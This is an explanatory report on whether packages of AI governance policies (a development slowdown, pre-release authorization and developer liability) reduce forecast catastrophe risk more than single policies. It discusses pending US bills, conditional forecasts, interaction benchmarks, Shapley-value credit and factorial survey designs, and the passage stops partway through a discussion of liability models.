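# Packages of AI governance policies compared with single policies in forecasts of risk reduction

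## The policies, the packages and the forecasts

AI governance policies are rules that governments or companies adopt to make advanced AI systems less dangerous. Some researchers try to quantify a policy's effect by asking forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is, and how likely it would be if the policy were in force. A few studies ask the same about a package, or bundle, which is a set of two or more policies that a forecaster assumes to be in force at once. A single measure is one policy in force while everything else goes on as expected.

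An imaginary forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%. Her estimate drops to 4% if she assumes that a government agency must approve every advanced model before its public release. It drops to 2% if she assumes a package that adds a legal limit on the speed of AI development and a duty on developers to pay for harm. These figures don't show whether the three policies help one another, whether they overlap, or whether the speed limit alone would lower the risk to 2%. To find out, she would have to estimate the risk under the speed limit alone and under the duty to pay alone. She would also need to know fairly exactly what each policy requires.

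### Slowdown, pre-release authorization and liability

A slowdown is a deliberate limit, set by law or by agreement, on how fast the capabilities of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) grow. It applies to developers during research and training, before a product is finished, and is meant to keep capabilities from advancing faster than the methods for testing and controlling them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

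One form of slowdown is a fixed waiting period after a new model is trained, during which the developer may not use it to help build the next one. The target is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor, faster each time. The resulting delay is shorter than the wait. If the next model needs 180 days of work at the present pace and the new model would double that pace, the work takes 90 days with no waiting period. With a 60-day wait, the developer does 60 days' worth of work at the old pace and the remaining 120 days' worth in another 60 days. The total is 120 days, a delay of 30. If the new model multiplies the pace by *s*, a wait of *w* days delays the successor by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the work outlasts the wait. At a tenfold speed-up, a 60-day wait causes a 54-day delay. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and a much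 larger effect on the runaway acceleration that its supporters fear.

Pre-release authorization requires a developer to submit an advanced model for testing and get a public authority's approval before releasing it. The rule is meant to prevent the sale or publication of models that customers could use to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that the developer cannot reliably control. As The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has compared such testing to the inspections that aircraft must pass before they enter service. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those other dangers. A rule that covers only release would not prevent a model from doing damage earlier, either inside the company that built it or through that company's internet connection.

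Many proposals let an agency block a model's release but don't require the agency to approve it first. The difference matters to a forecaster because if the agency does nothing, the model stays off the market only where approval is required. Either rule needs competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one governance blueprint, warns that a release gate would bind only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, which would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers to cover, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

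Liability is a legal duty on developers to pay for harm that their systems cause. Courts enforce it after the harm, but the prospect of paying can also influence developers beforehand. It addresses a company's temptation to skimp on safety when the company keeps the profit from a risky release and others bear the losses. Under fault-based liability, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not require. Both are weaker against catastrophes, because a court cannot collect damages larger than the company's assets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability a vital tool but says it is not enough on its own, because the incentives do not line up.

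### What the proposals contain

Lawmakers and companies have mostly put such measures forward in combination. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30, outlined US legislation with five elements and called them a minimum. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, set out what each would involve for companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks every time a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
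- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A waiting period would apply before a significantly more capable model could help to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

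The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great and it can be developed safely. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants to keep the existing fault-based liability rules and give companies no protection merely for complying with the new law. Those rules already apply, so this part of the package mostly preserves what a forecaster's starting figure should already include.

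Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a smaller version of the wait that Amodei wants in law. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work immediately. If the new model doubles the pace of research, the formula above gives a delay of 7 days, against 30 to 45 days under Amodei's proposed law. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" among US companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei may extend it if safety and security work falls short by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address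 security* (Johnson, 2026).

Three packages were before Congress in the first week of December 2026, and none had yet become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them and found that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

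The FRONTIER Act has changed the most of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original with four colleagues on July 23, Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte is not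 formally a sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a press release, carried by Targeted News Service, that described it as a "major AI safety package". Its core provision would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, which is pre-release authorization in the strict sense. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

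The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy. Two weeks before the draft came out, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline included mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The draft goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would sit inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use, and that the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs and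 to keep a specified level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

| Proposal | Limit on pace | Control before release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Wait of 60 to 90 days; capability thresholds | Outside testing; power to block release and training | Keeps existing fault-based rules |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No direct limit | Evaluations; power to block | None reported |
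| MONITOR Act | No direct limit | Approval before release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | CAISI may cap growth in capabilities or inputs | Government tests and standards; power to block | For models' unintended actions against third parties |

A forecast for "slowdown, authorization and liability together" is therefore the closest match to the SAFE AI Act, but the match is loose. The draft would allow but not require CAISI to set a pace limit, so a forecaster has to guess how strictly the agency would use the power. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028. A forecaster who treats the law as "in force" from the day it passes therefore counts 18 months of protection from measures that would not yet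 have started.

In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked the Senate for another package: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that paired a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A forecaster who counts only the measures such a bill adds, and not the state laws it overrides, will overrate it.

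### Reading a conditional forecast

Baseline risk is the probability a forecaster gives to a harm when the question specifies no policy. It depends first on how the harm is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then directly from AI. It also forecast a smaller AI harm event and financial losses from cybercrime. A policy could substantially reduce cybercrime but have almost no effect on the risk of 800 million deaths, so figures for different outcomes should not be compared with each other.

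Baseline risk is not the risk in a world without policy. It already takes in whatever laws and voluntary measures the forecaster expects, weighted by their chances. Let the forecaster from the opening example, with her baseline of 6%, give the approval rule a one-in-four chance of adoption. Her 4% with the rule and her unknown figure *x* without it must average out to the baseline:

0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × *x* = 6%

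This gives *x* ≈ 6.7%. The gap between a world with the rule and one without it is 2.7 percentage points, compared with only 2 points between the rule and the baseline. The more likely a policy already seems, the more a comparison with the baseline understates the difference between having the policy and not having it.

Her 4% is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some stated condition holds. The change from the baseline is commonly expressed as either a relative reduction, the share of baseline risk that disappears, or a point reduction, the fall in percentage points. The relative reduction is one third for the approval rule (2 ÷ 6) and two thirds for the package (4 ÷ 6), while the point reductions are 2 and 4. A second forecaster who goes from 0.6% to 0.4% under the approval rule reports the same relative reduction as the first but only a tenth of the point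 reduction. An average of point reductions across a group therefore mostly reflects the members with the highest baseline forecasts.

These figures do not necessarily measure how much a policy itself would change risk (its causal effect). For instance, Congress might pass a strict law only after a frightening accident, and a world that has had such an accident may already be more dangerous.

### Why there is no direct test

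A direct test would compare how often catastrophes occurred across many similar worlds, some with the package, some with each single measure and some with neither. There is only one world to observe, the catastrophe has not happened, and Congress has enacted none of the three packages. Waiting would provide little evidence either. Suppose the United States adopted a package and reached 2050 without a catastrophe. The chance of that outcome would have been 98% if the package cut the risk to 2%, and 94% if it did nothing and the risk stayed at 6%. The outcome would therefore raise the odds that the package had worked by a factor of only 98/94, or about 1.04.

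Researchers therefore work with substitutes. Some describe policy scenarios to AI models and collect the models' probability estimates. Others survey experts and superforecasters, sometimes in a Delphi study, where participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's earlier ones. In a broader exercise of this kind, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, drew up four possible states of the world in 2030. They then combined the judgments of subject experts and professional forecasters to look for the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. Researchers can also study what happened after governments adopted several measures together in fields where harm is common enough to count, though the harms and institutions differ from those of AI. The scarcest evidence is a forecast in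 which the same people, using the same definition of catastrophe, give one figure for a package and another for each of its parts.

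## How to calculate whether a package beats its parts

Whether a package outperforms its parts depends on the test used, even when a forecaster has estimated the risk under the package and under each part. Researchers who study combinations of drugs, hazards or policies use at least three tests. Let *R*₀ be the baseline risk, let *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ be the risks under a slowdown alone, pre-release authorization alone and liability alone, and let *P* be the risk under all three together.

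- The package beats the best single measure if *P* < min(*R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃).
- It beats simple addition if it removes more percentage points than the single measures do in total: *R*₀ − *P* > (*R*₀ − *R*₁) + (*R*₀ − *R*₂) + (*R*₀ − *R*₃).
- It beats the independence benchmark if *P* < *R*₀ × (*R*₁/*R*₀) × (*R*₂/*R*₀) × (*R*₃/*R*₀).

The independence benchmark multiplies risk ratios, which assumes that each measure removes the same share of the remaining risk whether or not the others are in place. Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) gives the expected joint effect of two drugs as *E*₁ + *E*₂ − *E*₁*E*₂, where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the drugs' separate effects, expressed as probabilities. The same formula works for relative risk reductions, so measures that separately remove 25% and 20% of a risk should together remove 25%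 + 20% − 5% = 40% of it.

In *Measuring Policy Instrument Interactions in Policy Mixes*, Maor and Howlett argue that measuring how policies interact requires first working out what they would achieve with no interaction. They use the sum of the policies' separate effects as this benchmark. They call a combination synergistic if it does better than the sum and counterproductive if it does worse.

### An invented example

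In an example with a baseline risk of 6%, a slowdown alone removes 25% of the risk and leaves 4.5%, authorization alone removes 20% and leaves 4.8%, and liability alone removes 5% and leaves 5.7%. The forecaster puts the risk under the whole package at 3.8%.

| Test | Risk that the package must get below | Result at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measure | 4.5% | Passes by 0.7 points |
| Independence benchmark | 6% × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 3.42% | Fails by 0.38 points |
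| Simple addition | 6% − 1.5% − 1.2% − 0.3% = 3.0% | Fails by 0.8 points |

The package removes 2.2 points of risk, which is more than any of its parts removes alone but less than the 2.58 points expected if the parts acted independently. The interaction is therefore negative. In Maor and Howlett's terms, the package would count as counterproductive, even though it leaves the least risk of any option.

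A package can easily beat its best single measure, which here is the slowdown. If adding a measure never raises the risk, the package cannot leave more risk than the slowdown alone, and it leaves less if authorization or liability contributes anything. A package that left a 4.49% risk would pass this test. Foucquier and Guedj therefore regard a drug combination that beats its best single drug as very limited evidence of synergy, except where one of the drugs is known to do nothing on its own. Failing the test would be more informative, because it would mean that the measures added to the slowdown did harm.

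The two stricter tests can disagree. A package at 3.2% would beat the independence benchmark but fall short of simple addition, so a researcher could report positive or negative interaction from the same forecast. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows the same problem in lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the effects gives 1.51% for people with both exposures and multiplying them gives about 5.8%, so the observed risk is far above the first benchmark and well below the second. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Reporting that two policies interact, without naming the scale, therefore tells readers little more than that both have some effect.

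### What the benchmarks assume about overlap

Each benchmark corresponds to an assumption about which catastrophes the measures would prevent. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe when none of the three policies is in force. A slowdown alone would prevent 150 of the 600, authorization 120 and liability 30. If no two measures prevent the same catastrophe, together they prevent 300, and the remaining risk is 3.0%, the same result as adding the separate reductions. If the slowdown prevents every catastrophe that the other two would, the package does no better than the slowdown alone, and the risk is 4.5%. If the measures overlap only by chance, authorization prevents a fifth of the 450 catastrophes that remain after the slowdown, and liability prevents one in twenty of the remaining 360. That leaves 342, or 3.42%.

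Bliss's own formula for two drugs allowed for different degrees of overlap. The review *Drug Combinations* gives the joint effect as *E*₁ + *E*₂(1 − *E*₁)(1 − *r*), where drug 1 is the stronger and *r* is the correlation between susceptibilities to the two drugs. The weaker drug adds nothing when *r* = 1, and the formula reduces to independence when *r* = 0. With a correlation of 0.5, the slowdown and authorization would together reduce risk by 32.5%, to 4.05%, compared with 3.6% under independence.

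A package forecast of 3.8% therefore doesn't prove that the measures interfere with one another, because they may prevent some of the same catastrophes. A forecast below 3.0% would mean that the package beats simple addition. If none of the measures ever causes a catastrophe, the package must then prevent some catastrophes that no single measure would have prevented. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) states the equivalent condition for two medical treatments.

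Ecologists have measured how much the choice of benchmark matters. *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors* (Dey and Koops, 2021) compared five rules for predicting how many animals or plants die when two stresses, such as heat and a pollutant, act together. All five rules assume that the stresses act independently. Across 250,000 simulated cases, the median gap between the highest and lowest predictions was 44 percentage points of mortality. In 121 real experiments, 54% of the joint effects lay within the range of the five predictions. A researcher who had tested those results against only one rule could easily have reported an interaction when another rule could explain the same result without one.

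There are also intermediate rules. In *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, Elvik and Høye (2022) first multiplied the shares of injuries that remain after each road-safety improvement, which is the independence benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a combined reduction of 49.6%. For their main results, they used a more cautious rule under which the strongest measure weakens the others. This rule raises the product of the shares to the power of the smallest share, which lowers the combined reduction to 38.1%. For the invented AI package, it predicts 6% × 0.57^0.75, or about 3.94%, so the package forecast of 3.8% would show slight positive interaction.

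### Small gaps and rough forecasts

Interaction is a small difference between larger numbers, so modest errors in the forecasts can create or erase it. If the forecaster had put the risk under a slowdown at 5.0% instead of 4.5%, the independence benchmark would have been exactly 3.8% and the interaction would have disappeared. Rounding can even reverse the sign. In whole percentages, the risks under the three single measures become 5%, 5% and 6%, and the risk under the package becomes 4%. The benchmark rises to 4.17%, so the package appears to beat it.

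Interactions between treatments are hard to detect even in large medical trials. Nova and colleagues re-examined seven trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs with a total of 27,020 participants. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither treatment, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone, and 2.7% with both. The joint reduction of 1.4 percentage points was larger than the sum of the separate reductions, 1.0 point. But the confidence interval for the interaction, as a share of the risk with neither treatment, ran from −0.116 to 0.340, so the data were compatible with synergy, no interaction or a negative interaction.

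Splitting one policy in two can also create a false sign of synergy. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that has a 25% effect at a dose of 4 and a 91% effect at a dose of 8. Someone who divided the larger dose between two tubes and treated them as different drugs would predict a joint effect of about 44% under independence, and would mistake the observed 91% for strong synergy. Similarly, two consecutive 30-day waiting periods are a single 60-day wait. If the 60-day wait is far more than twice as effective as a 30-day wait, a forecast for the "package" will beat every benchmark, but only because the rule is stricter.

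### Dividing the credit

Suppose now that the three measures combine exactly as they would if they were independent, so the package removes 2.58 points. The reduction credited to liability depends on when the analyst adds it. Liability removes 5% of the 6% baseline, or 0.30 points, if it is added first, but only 0.18 points if it is added after the slowdown and authorization have already lowered the risk to 3.6%.

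When epidemiologists divide the cases of a disease among its causes, each cause's share can depend on the order in which they count the causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and occupational dust together for 51.2%. An analyst who counts smoking first attributes the remaining 10.0% to dust, regardless of how much dust would account for on its own. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows that the contributions add up to the same total whichever cause the analyst removes first.

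One way to avoid choosing an order is to remove each measure from the full package and see how far the risk rises. These leave-one-out contributions are 1.14 points for the slowdown, 0.855 for authorization and 0.18 for liability. They total 2.175 points, which leaves about 0.4 of the package's 2.58-point reduction uncredited. Crediting each measure with what it removes alone gives too high a total, 3.0 points. In *Overlapping Policies and British Electricity Decarbonisation*, Green and Staffell ran into the leave-one-out problem when dividing a fall in carbon emissions among 14 changes to Britain's power system, and used Shapley values instead.

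A measure's Shapley value is its average contribution across every order in which the package's measures could be added. Three measures have six possible orders. Liability removes 0.30 points in the two orders where it comes first and 0.18 points in the two where it comes last. When it comes second, it removes 0.225 points if it follows the slowdown and 0.24 points if it follows authorization. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 0.2375 points.

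| Measure | Points removed if added first | Points removed if added last | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Authorization | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Liability | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to the full 2.58 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists its axioms: the shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must receive equal shares, and a player's share of two games combined must equal the sum of that player's shares in each. Lecture slides from Leipzig University give a formula that avoids listing every order, which becomes tedious as the package grows. In a package of *n* measures, a measure's contribution when it joins *k* others gets the weight *k*!(*n* − *k* − 1)!/*n*!. For three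 measures, the weights are one third for coming first, one sixth for joining each of the other two alone, and one third for coming last.

A legislator deciding whether to drop liability from a finished bill needs to know how much the bill would lose without it, which is 0.18 points. The fair share (the Shapley average) would overstate that loss by about a third.

### The eight scenarios

The averages above use the independence rule to calculate the risk under each pair of policies. To test the rule, a researcher has to ask about the pairs too. Each of the three policies can be in force or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios: no policies, three single policies, three pairs and the full package.

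A study that collects forecasts only for the baseline, the single measures and the package covers five of the eight combinations. The next table shows two invented sets of forecasts that match on those five figures but differ on one of the pairs.

| Policies in force | "Overlap" forecasts | "Backfire" forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00% | 6.00% |
| Slowdown | 4.50% | 4.50% |
| Authorization | 4.80% | 4.80% |
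| Liability | 5.70% | 5.70% |
| Slowdown and authorization | 4.00% | 3.60% |
| Slowdown and liability | 4.28% | 4.28% |
| Authorization and liability | 4.56% | 4.56% |
| All three | 3.80% | 3.80% |

In the overlap forecasts, the slowdown and authorization remove some of the same risk, and liability removes its usual 5% of the remaining risk. In the backfire forecasts, the slowdown and authorization combine as independence predicts, but adding liability raises the risk from 3.6% to 3.8%. Congress should keep liability in the package in the first case and drop it in the second, but it would get the same answers from the five-question study in both.

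An ordinary baseline already allows for the chance that the policies will pass, so the first of the eight scenarios has to specify that none of the three is in force. For the same reason, the scenario for the slowdown alone has to rule out the other two policies. Otherwise, the figures for the single policies already include some of the package's effect. The invented example avoids this problem only because it treats 6% as the risk with none of the policies in force.

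Statisticians call the complete set of scenarios a full factorial design. They often run only part of it to save money, and the three single measures plus the full package make up a standard half-size design. According to *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review for tissue engineers, such designs are suitable only when the interactions are negligible compared with the main effects. This is because of aliasing, which means the data cannot separate one effect from another. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment* describes a trial of 32 of the 64 possible combinations of six changes to the feedback that health workers receive. Its design mixed the interaction of any two changes with an interaction of the other four, which the researchers assumed was too small to matter. A half-size design for three policies can't rely on that assumption, because it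 mixes the effect of liability with the interaction between the slowdown and authorization. Adding a fifth question about the baseline reveals the sum of all the interactions, but not which policies they come from.

Each additional policy doubles the number of scenarios. The five elements of Amodei's outline would need 32, and seven policies would need 128. Green and Staffell ran a fast computer simulation of the power system 16,384 times for their 14 changes. The number of possible orders grows faster, to about 87 billion for 14 measures, although they all use the same 16,384 results. When there are too many orders to list, Ferguson and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 1,000 chosen at random.

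An AI model can answer all 32 questions about five policies many times, but a panel of experts would probably tire of them. A reasonable compromise is to ask about no policies, each policy, each pair and the full package, which takes 17 questions. The pairs show which policies overlap, and the full package gives some check on whether combining three or more policies has effects that can't be predicted from the pairs. Asking only about one change at a time takes fewer questions but misses all interactions. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* gives this as a reason to use factorial designs when testing the wording of prompts to language models, and the same reason applies to the policies a prompt describes.

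### High baselines, probabilities and odds

Simple addition can predict impossible risks. Another invented forecaster has a baseline of 80% and expects a risk of 40% under a slowdown, 50% under authorization and 60% under liability. Subtracting the three reductions of 40, 30 and 20 points from 80% leaves −10%. Dey and Koops give an example where addition exceeds 100% instead, in which two stresses that kill 55% and 50% of a population separately would together kill 105% of it. Addition gives a negative risk whenever the relative reductions add up to more than 100%. This can happen at a low baseline too, but the same relative reductions applied to 6% would give −0.75%, which is easier to mistake for a risk of about zero.

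Multiplying the risk ratios gives 80% × 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 18.75%, which is a possible probability. A researcher might instead multiply odds ratios, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The baseline odds are 80/20, or 4. Separately, a slowdown cuts them to 2/3, authorization to 1 and liability to 1.5, so the odds ratios are 1/6, 1/4 and 3/8. Multiplying the baseline odds by all three ratios gives 1/16, a probability of about 5.9%. If the forecaster puts the risk under the package at 10%, the interaction is positive using risk ratios but negative using odds ratios.

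The two rules give nearly the same prediction when the risk is small. In the example with a 6% baseline, the odds rule predicts 3.40% and the probability rule 3.42%. VanderWeele and Knol explain that odds ratios approximate risk ratios when the outcome is rare in every scenario, and that researchers often count an outcome as rare below 10%. They also note that most studies measure interaction on the odds scale, very likely because standard statistical software does so automatically.

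An analyst can thus adopt a benchmark without meaning to. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, cite a review of marine experiments in which the researchers in about a third of the studies put their data on a logarithmic scale, which tests whether effects multiply, and then discussed the results as if they had tested whether effects add. An analyst studying AI policies would cause a similar mix-up by averaging forecasts as log odds and then looking for interaction in the averages.

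Pimentel and colleagues also show that multiplying death rates and multiplying survival rates lead to different predictions. For the forecaster with the 80% baseline, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 20% with no policies and 60%, 50% or 40% with one. These are threefold, 2.5-fold and twofold improvements, and multiplying them together would put the chance of safety at 300%. Multiplying odds ratios avoids this problem because it gives the same prediction whether the odds are of catastrophe or of safety, and that prediction always stays between 0 and 100%. The drawback is that an odds ratio doesn't correspond to a fixed share of catastrophes prevented. An odds ratio of 1/4 removes 37.5% of an 80% risk but nearly 74% of a 6% risk. To test whether each measure prevents the same share of the catastrophes that the others leave, the researcher should multiply probabilities of catastrophe, and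 should choose that rule before seeing the forecasts.

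## Why the measures may strengthen or weaken each other

An AI catastrophe would probably require several things to go wrong in sequence. On one simplified path, a developer builds a dangerous model before anyone knows how to control it, releases the model without noticing the danger, and fails to withdraw it before the damage becomes catastrophic. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the earlier steps happened, the risk of catastrophe on this path is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%.

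When measures block different steps, the chances remaining at each step are multiplied to give the overall risk. If a slowdown cuts the chance that a developer builds such a model to 37.5%, authorization cuts the chance of release to 32%, and liability cuts the chance of a late withdrawal to 28.5%, the risk falls to 3.42%. This equals the independence benchmark for the earlier invented package, but only if each measure has no effect on the other two chances. If the slowdown also gave testers longer to spot the danger, it would lower the chance of release too, and the package would reduce risk by more than the benchmark implies.

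Measures overlap when they block the same step toward a catastrophe. If testers would catch a danger with one more month, a slowdown and an approval rule that each give them that month prevent the same catastrophes.

A package can also have almost no effect on one of the steps. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing and limits on release, and neglect what to do when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their emergency plans in advance. On the path above, a response measure that halved the chance of a late withdrawal would halve the whole risk, no matter how many preventive measures were already in place.

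Nobody has established which step each policy acts on, or how strongly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the structure of risk models as an open question. A forecaster who multiplies to combine the policies' effects is therefore assuming a structure, often without writing it down.

### Measures that fail together

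Safeguards that act at different steps can still fail for the same reason. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI models safe and tentatively conclude that many of them share ways of failing. These are technical methods, but the same arithmetic applies to policies.

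Two policies could fail together if they rely on the same safety test. Suppose a slowdown takes effect only when a government test finds a dangerous capability, and the agency uses the same test to decide whether to approve the model. If the test misses the danger, the slowdown doesn't start and the agency approves the model. The table shows three cases that start from a 6% risk.

| Dangerous models that the test detects | Catastrophes each policy then prevents | Risk under either policy alone | Risk under both | Lowest risk with any number of such policies |
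|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 3.6% | 2.16% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 3.6% | 2.40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 3.6% | 3.12% | 3.0% |

Each policy alone removes 40% of the risk in every row, so forecasts for the single measures are the same whether the test is good or poor. With the poor test, the package removes much less risk than it would if the policies worked independently, and no further policy based on that test could bring the risk below 3%.

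Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails for different reasons than the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In the bottom row, adding an equally strong third policy that relied on the same test would lower the risk by only about 0.1 points. A much weaker policy that removed 10% of any risk without relying on the test would lower it by 0.31 points. Liability could be such a policy, since victims and courts can act without the regulator. This matters for the three bills before Congress because each would rely on one new regulator.

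### Slowdown and authorization

The usual argument for combining a slowdown with authorization is that testers need time. Suppose an agency can properly test 12 models a year, but developers submit 20. If it approves the other eight untested, it tests 60% of them. Suppose also that testing every model would remove 20% of the risk, so authorization alone removes 12%, and that a slowdown that halves the number of models removes 25% on its own. With both in force, developers submit 10 models, the agency tests them all, and the package removes 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 40% of the risk. Adding the two separate effects gives 37%, and treating them as independent gives 34%, so the interaction is positive by either comparison.

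The result changes if the agency makes the eight untested models wait. Authorization then slows releases by itself, so the forecast for authorization alone already includes part of the benefit credited to the slowdown. A forecaster counts that part twice if they assume testers have enough time when forecasting authorization, and then credit the slowdown with giving testers that time.

A delay also has to produce knowledge, and economists disagree about when it does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can test an AI system on a limited group of users before full release. The trial may reveal how harmful the system is, and the chance of this rises with the number of users, up to a point. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to require a trial when uncertainty is high, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results.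 Waiting without a trial reveals nothing in this model, whereas in one by Acemoglu and Lensman, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe, society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favors delay. Gans has argued that faster adoption may be justified if people learn mainly by using AI and can still withdraw it.

During a slowdown, researchers can improve their tests using existing frontier models, but some dangers may appear only in the next model. The slowdown adds most to authorization if researchers spend the time on tests that will also work on the next model.

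A waiting period and a release rule overlap less for dangers that arise inside the companies, because only the waiting period restricts a developer's own use of a model. A forecaster who expects most of the risk to come from automated research should therefore expect little overlap between the two measures.

### Authorization and liability

Economists have studied how to combine safety regulation and liability since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary accidents and pollution. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell named four things that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he then built the first three into a formal argument for using both.

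In the model, a firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The firm knows *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms. Society would want each firm to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, its spending on care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets *y*, which victims sue with probability *q*, minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

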